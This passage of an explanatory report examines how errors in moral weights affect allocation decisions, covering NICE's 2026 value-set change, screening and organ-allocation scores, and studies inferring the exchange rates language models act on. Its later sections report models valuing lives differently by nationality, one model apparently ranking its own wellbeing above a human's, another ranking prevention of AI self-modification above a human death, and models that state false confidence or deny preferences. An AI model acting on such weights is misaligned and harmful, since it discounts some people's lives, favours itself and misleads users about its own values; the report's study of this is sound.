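An extra pound adds value in proportion to *a*/*s* if it goes to health and to (1 − *a*)/(1 − *s*) if it goes to schooling. The best split makes these equal, so health's share of the budget, *s*, should match its weight, *a*. A good with a weight of 0.5 should get half the money, and a small error in the weight shifts the budget only slightly.

To measure the loss, we can ask how much smaller a perfectly divided budget could be and still do as much good. When the correct share is one half, the answer is:

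loss = 1 − 2√(*s*(1 − *s*)) ≈ 2(*s* − 0.5)²

| Share spent on health (correct share 50%) | Error in the exchange rate | Loss, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.2 times | 0.5% |
| 60% | 1.5 times | 2.0% |
| 67% | 2 times | 5.7% |
| 75% | 3 times | 13.4% |
| 90% | 9 times | 40.0% |

For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error, so doubling the error from 5 to 10 percentage points makes the loss four times as large. At the best split, the last pound does equal good in either use, so moving one pound loses almost no good. Each further pound moved loses slightly more than the one before, so a larger error, which moves more money, also loses more per pound.

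A twofold error in an exchange rate costs less than 6% of the budget here, but in a choice between whole programmes it could lose up to half the value of the best option. The loss approaches the entire budget only as one good's share approaches zero, which can happen when a good is omitted.

### Flat maxima and equal weights

Psychologists who study decisions call this pattern a flat maximum: weights somewhat different from the best ones give almost equally good results. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats this as an advantage because it lets people use a cheaper or simpler scoring system without losing much accuracy. Some researchers went further and argued that people often don't need to estimate weights at all.

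*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) considers formulas that predict an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several standardised measures. Suppose the measures are uncorrelated and the best weight for each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Replacing all the weights with 0.5 then reduces the share of variation that the formula explains by an average of 1/48 per measure, or about two percentage points. Wainer gives 1/96 because the proof omits a factor of two. The argument requires knowing whether each measure raises or lowers the outcome.

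Real data gave similar results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). For 90 psychology students in Illinois, a formula with equal weights on ten measures predicted first-year grades with a correlation of 0.60. Random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51, and fellow students who made their own predictions averaged 0.33. The best possible weights for this group reached 0.69, but weights fitted to some students and tested on others reached only 0.57, below the 0.60 for equal weights. But equal weights did clearly worse at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis in 861 psychiatric patients, with a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.46 for fitted weights.

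These results do not apply directly to choices between programmes. A good student tends to do well on every measure, so most sensible weights produce similar rankings. But a decision-maker can immediately discard any programme that yields less health and less schooling than another. Among the remaining programmes, more health always comes with less schooling, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights.

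McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, makes this objection and calculates how much value a chooser loses by using the wrong weights. In the main example, the options lie on a quarter circle, with the amount of one good on each axis, so a chooser can have a lot of one good or a fair amount of both. The correct weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A chooser who uses equal weights gets about 90% of the best possible value, and one who reverses the two weights gets only 60%. But a chooser whose estimate of the smaller weight is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 gets at least 95%.

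How much value equal weights can lose also depends on how the goods trade off. If one option is nearly the best in both goods, equal weights lose at most 8% of the best value. If gaining some of one good means giving up almost as much of the other, they can lose up to 47%, and putting all the weight on the more important good is usually better. The potential loss from equal weights also grows with the number of goods.

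McClelland and Dawes both discuss a decision by the Denver police about which bullets to use. One aim was to stop an armed person from firing back, and another was to avoid killing or seriously injuring the person shot. City officials could not agree on how to weigh these aims, so two researchers suggested equal weights. Dawes considers the result a success because the chosen bullet served both aims better than the old one. It was therefore an improvement whatever the correct weights were, but not necessarily the best bullet available.

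McClelland found that only three of the 80 bullets could win under any set of weights. On scales from 0 to 1 for stopping power and safety, they scored (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0). The switching values for the weight on stopping power are 0.33 and 0.54, so equal weights select the compromise bullet in the middle. These scores also show how much of the best value each bullet would secure:

| Correct weight on stopping power | Safest bullet | Compromise bullet | Bullet with the most stopping power |
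|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 100% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 65% | 100% |

Equal weights do well if safety matters more, but lose about a third of the value if the correct weight on stopping power is 0.7. With so few options, there is no flat maximum where small errors in the weights make little difference. Losses come in sharp steps instead, and mistakenly changing a weight from 0.4 to 0.6 loses 36% of the value.

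### How much a ranking of weights can do

People who can't give exact weights can often rank the goods by importance. A common way to turn the ranking into numbers is to average all the sets of weights that fit it. For three goods, this gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found this method more accurate than two other formulas based on rankings.

In *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, Lakmayer and Danielson (2025) simulated many decisions with known correct weights and counted how often each method found the best option. With three goods and three options, equal weights found it 66–72% of the time and the averaging method about 89%. With nine goods and nine options, equal weights found it 47–59% of the time and the averaging method about 80%. Choosing at random would succeed 33% of the time with three options and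 11% with nine. These success rates don't show how much value the wrong choices lost.

Asking people for the ratios between weights can lead to better decisions than asking them to rank the weights, even when they make mistakes. In the simulations in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998), ratios did better when the random errors were small or moderate, and the two methods did equally well when the errors were large. Both did much better than equal weights in every case. The simulated errors were random, however, and a bias that pushed every answer in the same direction could do more damage.

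A useful ranking has to compare the amounts at stake. Almost everyone would agree that a QALY matters more than a year of schooling, but this does not settle the choice between A and B, which differ by 100 QALYs and 500 years of schooling. Someone who judges that the 500 years matter more than the 100 QALYs can choose B without knowing whether the correct weight is 0.25 or 2.5.

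## What happened when real weights were changed

In 2026 NICE replaced the value set behind its decisions. This change is unusually well documented because researchers with access to NICE's past calculations had already worked out how the results would differ. Other evidence comes from a cancer-screening model and from the algorithms that allocate kidneys, lungs and livers.

### England's new value set

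Biz and colleagues reran the economic models behind 39 NICE decisions from 37 appraisals published between 2016 and August 2024. They replaced the health-state values from the old three-level questionnaire with the new UK values for the five-level one and changed no other inputs. They had no individual patients' answers, so they converted each average value with a formula fitted to the answers of 50,000 people who had filled in both questionnaires.

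NICE summarised the median changes and compared the groups with its own recent workload:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY gained | Share of NICE's recent appraisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% | 56% |
| Not cancer, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% | 23% |
| Not cancer, doesn't extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% | 20% |

Costs stayed the same, so the 37% drop in QALYs raised the cost per QALY by 59%.

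All 17 cancer decisions moved in the medicine's favour, and all 11 decisions about medicines that don't extend life moved against it. The second group included treatments for migraine, psoriasis, ulcerative colitis and sleep apnoea. Of the 11 medicines that extend life in other diseases, 7 became better value and 4 became worse value.

### Why cancer drugs gained and migraine drugs lost

The best and worst states have almost the same values in both sets, but most states in between now have higher values. The average across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. In the models, the values of severe states rose the most, which narrowed the gap between severe and mild illness.

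Suppose the value of a bad health state rises from 0.50 to 0.65 and the value of a better one rises from 0.70 to 0.78. A drug that gives a patient an extra year in the bad state used to gain 0.50 QALYs and now gains 0.65, or 30% more. A drug that moves a patient from the bad state to the better one for a year used to gain 0.20 QALYs and now gains 0.13, or 35% less. The second drug looks worse even though both values rose, because its benefit is the difference between them and the bad state's value rose more.

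These figures fit the earlier formula for a systematic error, *a* + *bv*, with *a* = 0.325 and *b* = 0.65. The value of an improvement in quality of life therefore shrinks to 65% of what it was, while the value of an added year is multiplied by 0.65 and then increased by 0.325.

A drug that both improves quality of life and extends survival can become better or worse value under the new values. Suppose a patient would live 4 years in the bad state without treatment. The drug raises those 4 years to the better state and adds *L* more years there. The gain was 4 × 0.20 + 0.70*L* under the old values and is 4 × 0.13 + 0.78*L* under the new ones. The two are equal when *L* is 3.5 years, so the drug becomes better value if it adds more than that and worse value if it adds less. Biz and colleagues found this pattern in their mixed group, where the medicines that became better value were mostly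 those whose benefit came from longer survival.

A few comparisons reverse, because the two sets rank some pairs of states in opposite orders. A treatment that moves a patient from one such state to the other would count as an improvement under one set and as harm under the other.

### Was the old value set wrong?

On the median figures, a cancer drug's benefit rose by 13.7%, while the benefit of a drug that only improves quality of life fell by 37%. The exchange rate between them therefore changed by a factor of 1.8, close to the twofold errors that are common between health and other goods. If one set of weights is right, a health service that used the other to choose between two such drugs could get as little as 55% of the best available value.

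It is harder to say which set is right. According to NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L*, people now seem less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, although changes in method may explain part of the difference. OHE points out that the new value set tends to favour longer survival over better quality of life, whereas in other research many people put quality of life first when asked how the health service should treat patients near the end of life. These results can both be true, because the value set reflects what people want for themselves, not what they want from a public budget.

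### How many recommendations would change

Biz and colleagues don't report how many of the 39 recommendations would have flipped. Companies sell many drugs to the NHS at confidential discounts, so the published results use undiscounted prices. The researchers also ran the models with the discounted prices and found the same general trends, but could not publish those figures. They chose the cases to include enough of each type, so they can't estimate the total effect on the NHS budget from this sample.

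Judging by the medians, drugs that don't extend life are most exposed to the new value set. At the upper end of NICE's standard threshold, £35,000 per QALY, such a drug would fail if it cost more than about £22,000 per QALY calculated with the old values. A cancer drug would pass if it cost less than about £39,800 on the same basis. Before the threshold and the value set both changed in 2026, the upper limit was £30,000 for either drug. Together, the two changes raised the limit for the typical cancer drug by about a third and lowered it for the typical quality-of-life drug by about a quarter.

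NICE does not expect a significant negative effect on its recommendations or on patients' access, because prices can adjust. The medicines that lost the most tend to add very few QALYs, so a small price cut could greatly reduce their cost per QALY. NICE bases this expectation partly on confidential commercial data, which outsiders can't check.

The size of the price cut needed depends on what the drug replaces. Suppose a drug costs £5,000 a year and replaces one that costs £4,000. If its QALY gain falls by 37%, its extra cost has to fall from £1,000 to £630 to keep the cost per QALY unchanged, which takes a price cut of only 7.4%. If the drug replaces nothing, the whole £5,000 is extra cost and the price has to fall by 37%. NICE's argument is therefore convincing for a drug that is slightly better and slightly more expensive than an existing one, but much weaker for the first treatment for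 a condition.

The switch could also have affected the extra weight that NICE gives to severe illness, but in a second study that weight fell in only two of 57 decisions. The weight depends on which band a patient group's estimated QALY shortfall falls into, and the bands are wide, so even a drop of 3 QALYs or more did not always move a group into a lower band.

### Adoption and the industry's response

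NICE consulted on the new value set in spring 2026 and adopted it in August. The ABPI had checked 71 appraisals of its own and found the same pattern. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the ABPI, Lamb (2026) writes that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions. The association wants close monitoring, and further measures if the change keeps new medicines from patients. It has an interest in stressing this risk because its members would have to cut their prices, but its concern is consistent with the arithmetic.

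To see who might lose, NICE reviewed 214 recent appraisals and found that 39 were for non-cancer medicines that don't extend life, including treatments for multiple sclerosis, ulcerative colitis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy. NICE adopted the value set anyway, saying it measures health benefits more accurately. It promised to brief its committees on the groups at risk and to accept other measures of quality of life where the EQ-5D is unsuitable.

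The new values apply only to evaluations that started after NICE updated its manuals. Their effect on recommendations will therefore emerge gradually and will be hard to separate from the effects of the higher threshold.

### A screening programme that depended on one value

Changing a single health-state value can reverse a conclusion if the expected benefit is small. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of anal cancer screening in women with cervical neoplasia* (Cromwell, Gaudet and colleagues, 2016) modelled a screening programme in British Columbia for women who had had precancerous changes of the cervix, who have a higher risk of anal cancer. The model followed 10,000 women with screening and 10,000 without for 50 years.

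Screening cost an extra C$82 per woman and lengthened life by an average of 0.0043 years, or about a day and a half. That comes to about C$20,600 per life-year, which the researchers considered cost-effective. However, screening reduced QALYs by an average of 0.036 per woman, equivalent to about 13 days in full health.

The loss comes from treating lesions, most of which would never have become cancer. About 12% of the women had a lesion at the start, but screening prevented fewer than 8 cancers a year per 100,000 women. In the model, a year in which surgeons removed a lesion had a weight of 0.87, while a year with an undetected lesion had a weight of 0.98, the same as a year without one. Finding and removing a lesion therefore lowered a woman's QALYs by 0.11 that year and brought no benefit unless it prevented cancer.

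When the researchers lowered the value of living with an undetected lesion from 0.98 to 0.90, screening gained QALYs instead of losing them. Under that assumption, removing a lesion reduces QALYs by only 0.03 in the year of the operation and adds 0.08 in each later year that the woman would otherwise have lived with the lesion.

An error of 0.08 is within the range that a different survey or model can produce. But 0.90 seems too low here, since a woman is unlikely to lose that much quality of life to a symptomless lesion she doesn't know about. The researchers had no values for anal lesions and borrowed theirs from studies of cervical screening. The original loss was not statistically different from zero, and when they varied all the inputs together, gains were nearly as common as losses.

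They also calculated what it would be worth to know each input exactly. Knowing the value of living with an undetected high-grade lesion was worth about C$475 per woman at C$50,000 per QALY, almost six times the cost of the screening. When they counted only life-years, no input was worth more than 48 cents. A study of these women's quality of life would therefore have been a much better investment than a more precise estimate of the cost of a test.

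### A conclusion that survived

A French trial had a much more robust result. In *Psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers among people with mental illness*, Loubière, Loundou and colleagues (2023) studied 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related condition who had all been admitted to hospital against their will in the previous year. Trained workers who had experienced mental illness offered to help half of them write down how they wanted doctors to treat them in a future crisis. The others received the usual care.

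Over a year, the first group spent an average of 45 days in hospital, compared with 57 in the other group. The first group's care cost €4,286 less per person, and they gained 0.045 more QALYs. The researchers varied the health-state values across their 95% intervals, raised and lowered hospital costs by 30%, and doubled the cost of the programme. The programme remained cheaper and better in every case.

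No exchange rate between health and money can overturn a result like this, because it involves no trade-off between them. The calculation also omits liberty. The programme reduced the share of people admitted to hospital against their will by 32%, so counting liberty separately would strengthen the case for it.

These tests covered errors in the weights and costs, but not every error in the facts. The group with the directives started with an average health-state value 0.041 higher, and over a year that gap alone would equal 0.041 QALYs. About a third of the participants also missed the final interview. The health gain may therefore be smaller than it looks, although the savings would remain.

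### Kidneys: the order mattered more than the numbers

Allocation algorithms apply the same weights to thousands of patients, so researchers can change the weights in a simulation and count the patients who gain and lose. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) is an early example. A kidney exchange serves patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. The donors swap, so each gives a kidney to another donor's intended recipient. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie.

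The researchers took the weights for breaking these ties from a survey. They first asked 100 people which traits should matter, then asked 289 others to choose between pairs of imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This made eight profiles and 28 pairs. A statistical model turned the answers into a weight *p* for each profile, such that:

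chance of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

The young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a weight of 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.236, and the older heavy drinker with cancer got 0.003.

In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients with or without the survey weights. The weights made patients with the top profile nearly twice as likely to find a match as those with the bottom one, whereas without them each profile had about the same chance. Almost all of the change affected pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

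The researchers then kept the order of the eight profiles but narrowed the weights to a range of 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed. If two sets of swaps differ by only one patient, the choice between them depends only on which patient ranks higher. The size of the weights matters in more complicated ties. With the original weights, for example, the top and bottom profiles total 1.003 and the second and third total 0.339, so the algorithm chooses the top and bottom. With the narrowed weights, the totals are 1.993 and 1.997, so it chooses the second and third. Such cases must have been rare or have largely offset one another.

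The rule of maximising the number of transplants first also limited the damage the weights could do. Without it, one patient with a weight of 1 would outscore four with a weight of 0.236, and the algorithm could give up three transplants to save the patient with the higher weight. The survey doesn't justify that choice. A ratio of 1 to 0.236 means only that about 81% of people would pick the first patient over the second, and people can agree strongly about a small difference. Freedman and colleagues used the weights only for ties because they had never asked anyone to compare one patient with several. They presented the method as a demonstration and did not recommend the weights for real use.

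### Lungs: a wrong weight from a faulty simulation

When the US lung score took effect on 9 March 2023, it gave patients points using the wrong weight for blood type. Patients with type O can only receive lungs from type O donors, but those lungs can also go to patients with other types. If the score gives type O patients too few points, patients with other types will receive lungs that type O patients need.

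Committee minutes from OPTN (2023) list the original points, and UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) lists the ones that replaced them on 27 September:

| Blood type | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.4550 | 5 |
| B | 0.2439 | 2.2382 |
| A | 0.0455 | 0.3032 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

The original points for blood type O were too low because of a factual error. According to HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, the simulations behind the policy did not screen out incompatible blood types. Simulated type O patients could therefore receive lungs that real ones could not, which made them seem to need less help. The live system screened correctly, so real type O patients received fewer transplants than the simulations had predicted.

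Medical Xpress (2024) reports that, in the network's six-month review, lung transplants rose by 11.2% overall and fewer candidates died while waiting, but transplants for type O patients fell from 646 to 601. If they had risen at the overall rate, there would have been about 718. The policy succeeded on its main measures, but those measures alone did not show the harm to type O patients.

Type O candidates had a 0.4-point lead over type A candidates, when it should have been about 4.7 points. The error was only about 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, but candidates compete directly for each pair of lungs, so a few points can decide who receives them. The example also shows why a published standard is useful. The network's stated aim was "more proportional access" for all blood types (OPTN 2023), so people could see that the points failed to provide it without settling a moral disagreement.

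Routine monitoring caught the error. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* states that the warning came in the network's three-month report. The network corrected the points less than seven months after the policy began, and HRSA reports that transplants for type O patients then increased.

### Livers and the five-year limit

The score used to allocate livers in the United Kingdom raises a harder problem, because people disagree about what it should measure. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in 2018. The British Liver Trust explains that the scheme offers each liver to a named adult, using a Transplant Benefit Score that combines information about the donor and the patient.

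PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient groups, objects that the score counts only the years of life gained within the first five years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a younger patient would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while an older patient would live 1 year without and 12 with. The younger patient gains 27 years and the older one 11. But within the first five years, the younger patient gains only 2 and the older one 4, so the older patient gets the liver.

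The limit gives every year after the fifth a weight of zero, which makes those years an omitted good. One reason for having some limit is that predictions over decades are much less certain, and another is that counting every future year would put older patients at a large disadvantage. PSC Support replies that more data are now available and that the score should emphasize later years more.

The groups also question how the score treats age within the five years. They quote research that found the score predicted more benefit for older patients, even some too healthy to qualify for the waiting list, than for many younger patients with severe disease. If so, changing the time limit would not be enough, because the predictions may be wrong.

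The scheme achieved its aim. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. This does not answer the patient groups' criticism, because some younger patients could still have waited too long even though total deaths fell.

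Such a score is also difficult to keep up to date. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports that an attempt to update the estimates behind the score produced "some unexpected results". Investigators examined which years' patients the model used as its baseline, and the scheme's advisory group agreed to switch from the earliest group to patients who joined the list between 2013 and 2016. The updated estimates came into use in October 2022, more than four years after the scheme began.

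## The weights AI systems act on

Language models have no published moral weights, unlike the scores used to allocate lungs and livers, so researchers infer the weights from the models' choices. These choices are fairly consistent within one kind of question, but the inferred exchange rates can change a lot when the wording or task changes.

### From choices to exchange rates

The best-known method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The model answered "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred. The researchers asked each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter regardless of the order.

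They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses it. Each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model chooses outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a value of 0 into a 50% chance and a value of 1 into an 84% chance. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted chances match the model's answers. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 50% for random answers.

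To get an exchange rate, the researchers repeated this for different amounts of each good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to the results:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *N* is the number of units, *b* is the utility of one unit, and *a* measures how much the utility rises with the number. Two amounts count the same if their curves give the same utility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.5 for lives in two countries, while *b* is 1.15 for the first country and 0 for the second. One life in the first country has a utility of 1.15. Saving *N* people in the second matches that when 0.5 ln(*N*) = 1.15, so *N* is about 10.

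The result depends heavily on *a*. If *a* were 0.25 for both countries, the same gap of 1.15 would imply an exchange rate of about 100 to 1. An extreme exchange rate can therefore reflect either strong favouritism or only slight favouritism in a model whose answers hardly depend on whether 10 or 100 people survive.

### Lives in different countries

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above those in China, and those in China above those in the United States. The same model may deny such preferences if asked directly. A system that acted on the ten-to-one rate would save one Japanese patient instead of nine American ones. By the factor rule, it could secure as little as a tenth of the best available value.

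Critics doubted that the question measured the value of a life. It described each option as an observation about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. One critic argued that this makes each option a piece of news. News that an American has recovered from malaria is ambiguous, because malaria is so rare in the United States that the case might point to an outbreak, while the same news from Nigeria is simply good. Someone who values all lives equally could therefore prefer the Nigerian news. The actual questions were about terminal illness, which is common everywhere, so this effect should be weaker, though it might not disappear.

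The critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stating both consequences of each choice. One option might state that 600 people in one group survive and 500 in another die, and the other that the 600 die and the 500 survive. The gaps between nationalities and between religions became much smaller, but some remained.

The paper's first author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities should be expected to differ. The original results had also held up when the question specified that the patients would otherwise die. But the author agreed that the models have no single utility function, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. A model that helps to allocate treatment will probably reason first, although a hospital that needs instant answers might use one that doesn't.

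The study also compared the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in QALYs, and concluded that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In the critic's smaller test of GPT-4o-mini, QALYs for "you" scored far higher than QALYs for an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture. The word "you" may therefore have been taken to mean a human being. It is also unclear what a year in full health would mean for a language model.

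A model's ranking of a group can also depend more on the group's label than on the people in it. When someone later applied the method to newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among the immigration-related groups and "illegal aliens" second lowest. Both labels describe the same people, so no consistent weight on their lives could produce both rankings.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities changed when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options or inserted long stretches of unrelated computer code. The utilities stayed highly correlated, but correlation is a weak test of whether an exchange rate is stable. A model that always ranks saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt, will have strongly correlated utilities from one test to the next even if the dollar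 value it places on a life has doubled.

### The same choice in a different task

Models usually face such choices as part of a larger task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether the task changes the weights in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, from a small Llama model to Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half compared countries, and the rest compared 50 outcomes, such as averting a death in a particular region, adding a year of life, receiving $1 million or saving 100 elephants.

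The models made each choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. They could reason for up to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) before answering.

The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed much more. The researchers calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two contexts, a rate typically shifted by a factor of 1.55. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89 across all five.

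More capable models were not more stable. The median factor was 1.69 for the small Llama model and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other contexts.

These shifts are more than ordinary noise. In the comparisons between countries, changing the context significantly altered 37% of the results for Llama 3.3 70B, while rewording the question altered 10% and changing the randomness of the model's output altered 5%. Results without a task were often further from the average than results with one, so leaving out the task doesn't reveal the model's "true" weights.

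On average across the models, one pair in ten shifted by a factor of at least 22, but these largest shifts need some caution because the researchers measured utilities from a baseline of "no change", which counts as 0. If an outcome's utility is close to 0, a tiny change in it can multiply the ratio. The median shift is more reliable, but it is only a rough guide to how an exchange rate between QALYs and schooling would move, because it describes ratios of utilities, not how many units of one good equal a unit of another.

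With that caveat, we can apply the factor of 2.47 to the schooling example, where the correct weight for a year of schooling is 0.25 QALYs. If 0.25 is the highest weight that a system uses in any context, its lowest is about 0.10. If 0.25 is the lowest, its highest is about 0.62. At 0.62, the system still funds option B, which includes the schooling, and loses nothing. At 0.10, which is below the switching value of 0.20, it funds option A and loses 25 QALYs. The typical shift, a factor of 1.55, could cause the same loss by lowering the weight to 0.16.

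A system that uses different weights for different tasks can also lose QALYs through a series of swaps, whatever the correct weight is, as in the earlier example of switching between reasonable weights.

### Longer lives or higher incomes

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) directly compared a model's weights with people's on a trade-off that matters for health policy. They wrote 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each, covering work, family, hobbies and the cause of death. They randomly varied details such as the age at death, from 60 to 90, and the household income, by up to a third either way. A broadly representative sample of 2,907 Americans read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was given the same 29,748 choices twice, once answering immediately and once after reasoning.

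The researchers estimated how much each detail affected the choices. Dividing the effect of a longer life by the effect of a higher income gives the value of longevity relative to income. In this table, the first two rows set the human value at 1:

| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a longer life, relative to income | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
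| Value placed on hardship at work, relative to income | 1 | 0.69 | 1.75 |
| Agreement with a randomly chosen person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, partly because its answers were less random. Reasoning improved its predictions slightly but moved both exchange rates further from the human ones, so a model that predicts choices better does not necessarily weigh goods more as people do. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make the model focus on the most striking parts of a story, while trading income against years of life may depend more on intuition.

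For immediate answers, the data don't rule out that the model and people have the same exchange rates. After reasoning, the only statistically clear difference is in the value of longevity. Reasoning may therefore have opposite effects in different settings, since it reportedly brought GPT-4o's weights for different nationalities closer together.

The researchers prompted GPT-5.4 to choose as a person would, so the results mainly show how well it can reproduce human preferences. A model that predicts those preferences accurately could still use different weights when it gives advice or spends money. People were also choosing a life for themselves, as in the interviews used to derive QALYs, and might weigh income and longevity differently when deciding for strangers.

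### What doctors and models put first

Chandak and colleagues compared the recommendations of 12 models with those of 25 physicians, working mainly in US academic medicine, on the clinical dilemmas described earlier. The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same recommendation. Each model answered every case ten times, and in 82% of the cases a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times. The models were consistent even in cases where the physicians were sharply divided.

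The fitted priorities are shares that add up to 100%. The physicians as a group gave 43.7% to the patient's autonomy. Eight of the models had priorities within the range of individual physicians, but GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. A patient who consulted one of these four would tend to get advice that put medical benefit, safety or fairness ahead of the patient's wishes.

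These shares don't show how much benefit would justify overriding a patient once, so they are not exchange rates. They were also sensitive to the re-tagging described earlier. The top priority stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two. But GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians, so the existence of the gap seems more reliable than its measured size.

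A popular model would apply the same priorities in every similar conversation, so an error in them, like an error in a published value set, would not average out over many decisions. A physician with unusual priorities affects a limited number of patients, who can ask for a second opinion.

### Kidneys and coin flips

Some models give one feature so much weight that the others hardly count. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models the pairs of kidney patients from Freedman and colleagues' survey. The patients differed in age, drinking and history of skin cancer. People and models agreed on the two patients who should come first and the two who should come last. For the patients in between, people gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the opposite.

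The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. Most people generally favoured younger patients, but would sometimes choose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. If one feature always decides, no finite exchange rate between features can describe the choices. The other features only break ties, so they are almost omitted from the decision.

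The weight models give to drinking may also depend on how a question describes the patients. In the study by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, models tended to choose at random between a patient with a habit such as heavy drinking and one without. In this study, drinking determined some models' choices in every case where the patients differed on it.

Another set of questions compared patients on features such as expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list, obesity and past crimes. Where the features conflicted, the models gave more weight than people did to the years gained and to how much the patient would work after the transplant. People gave more weight to obesity and to waiting time, a fairness consideration that QALYs omit. The models' choices were thus closer to maximising life-years, which a QALY calculation also favours.

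The models also rarely expressed doubt. On 14 pairs of patients, 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most of the cases, but the models seldom did, and four other ways of expressing indecision made little difference. A user who sees only a model's confident answer would not learn that thoughtful people disagree about the case.

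### Stated weights that models fail to use

An obvious remedy is to tell the model which weights to use. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models. The models read the records of 768 women and classified each woman as at high or low risk of diabetes. The prompt stated how bad it would be to miss a case compared with raising a false alarm.

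If *p* is the chance that the patient will develop diabetes, a "high" classification has the lower expected cost when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for classifying a patient as high-risk is 1/21, or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is about 95%. A model that weighs these errors properly should therefore classify more patients as high-risk under the first weighting.

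The researchers examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. From these, they could estimate a patient's risk about as well as standard statistical methods can, and could tell which error the prompt had described as worse. The models therefore contained both pieces of information the decision required.

Their answers seldom combined the two correctly. Raising the cost ratio from 2 to 20 moved the answers in the right direction for both kinds of error in only two of 12 tests, which covered four models and three wordings of the costs. The two larger models passed with the original wording but failed with both paraphrases. In most of the failed tests, a bigger number moved the answers in the same direction whichever error it described.

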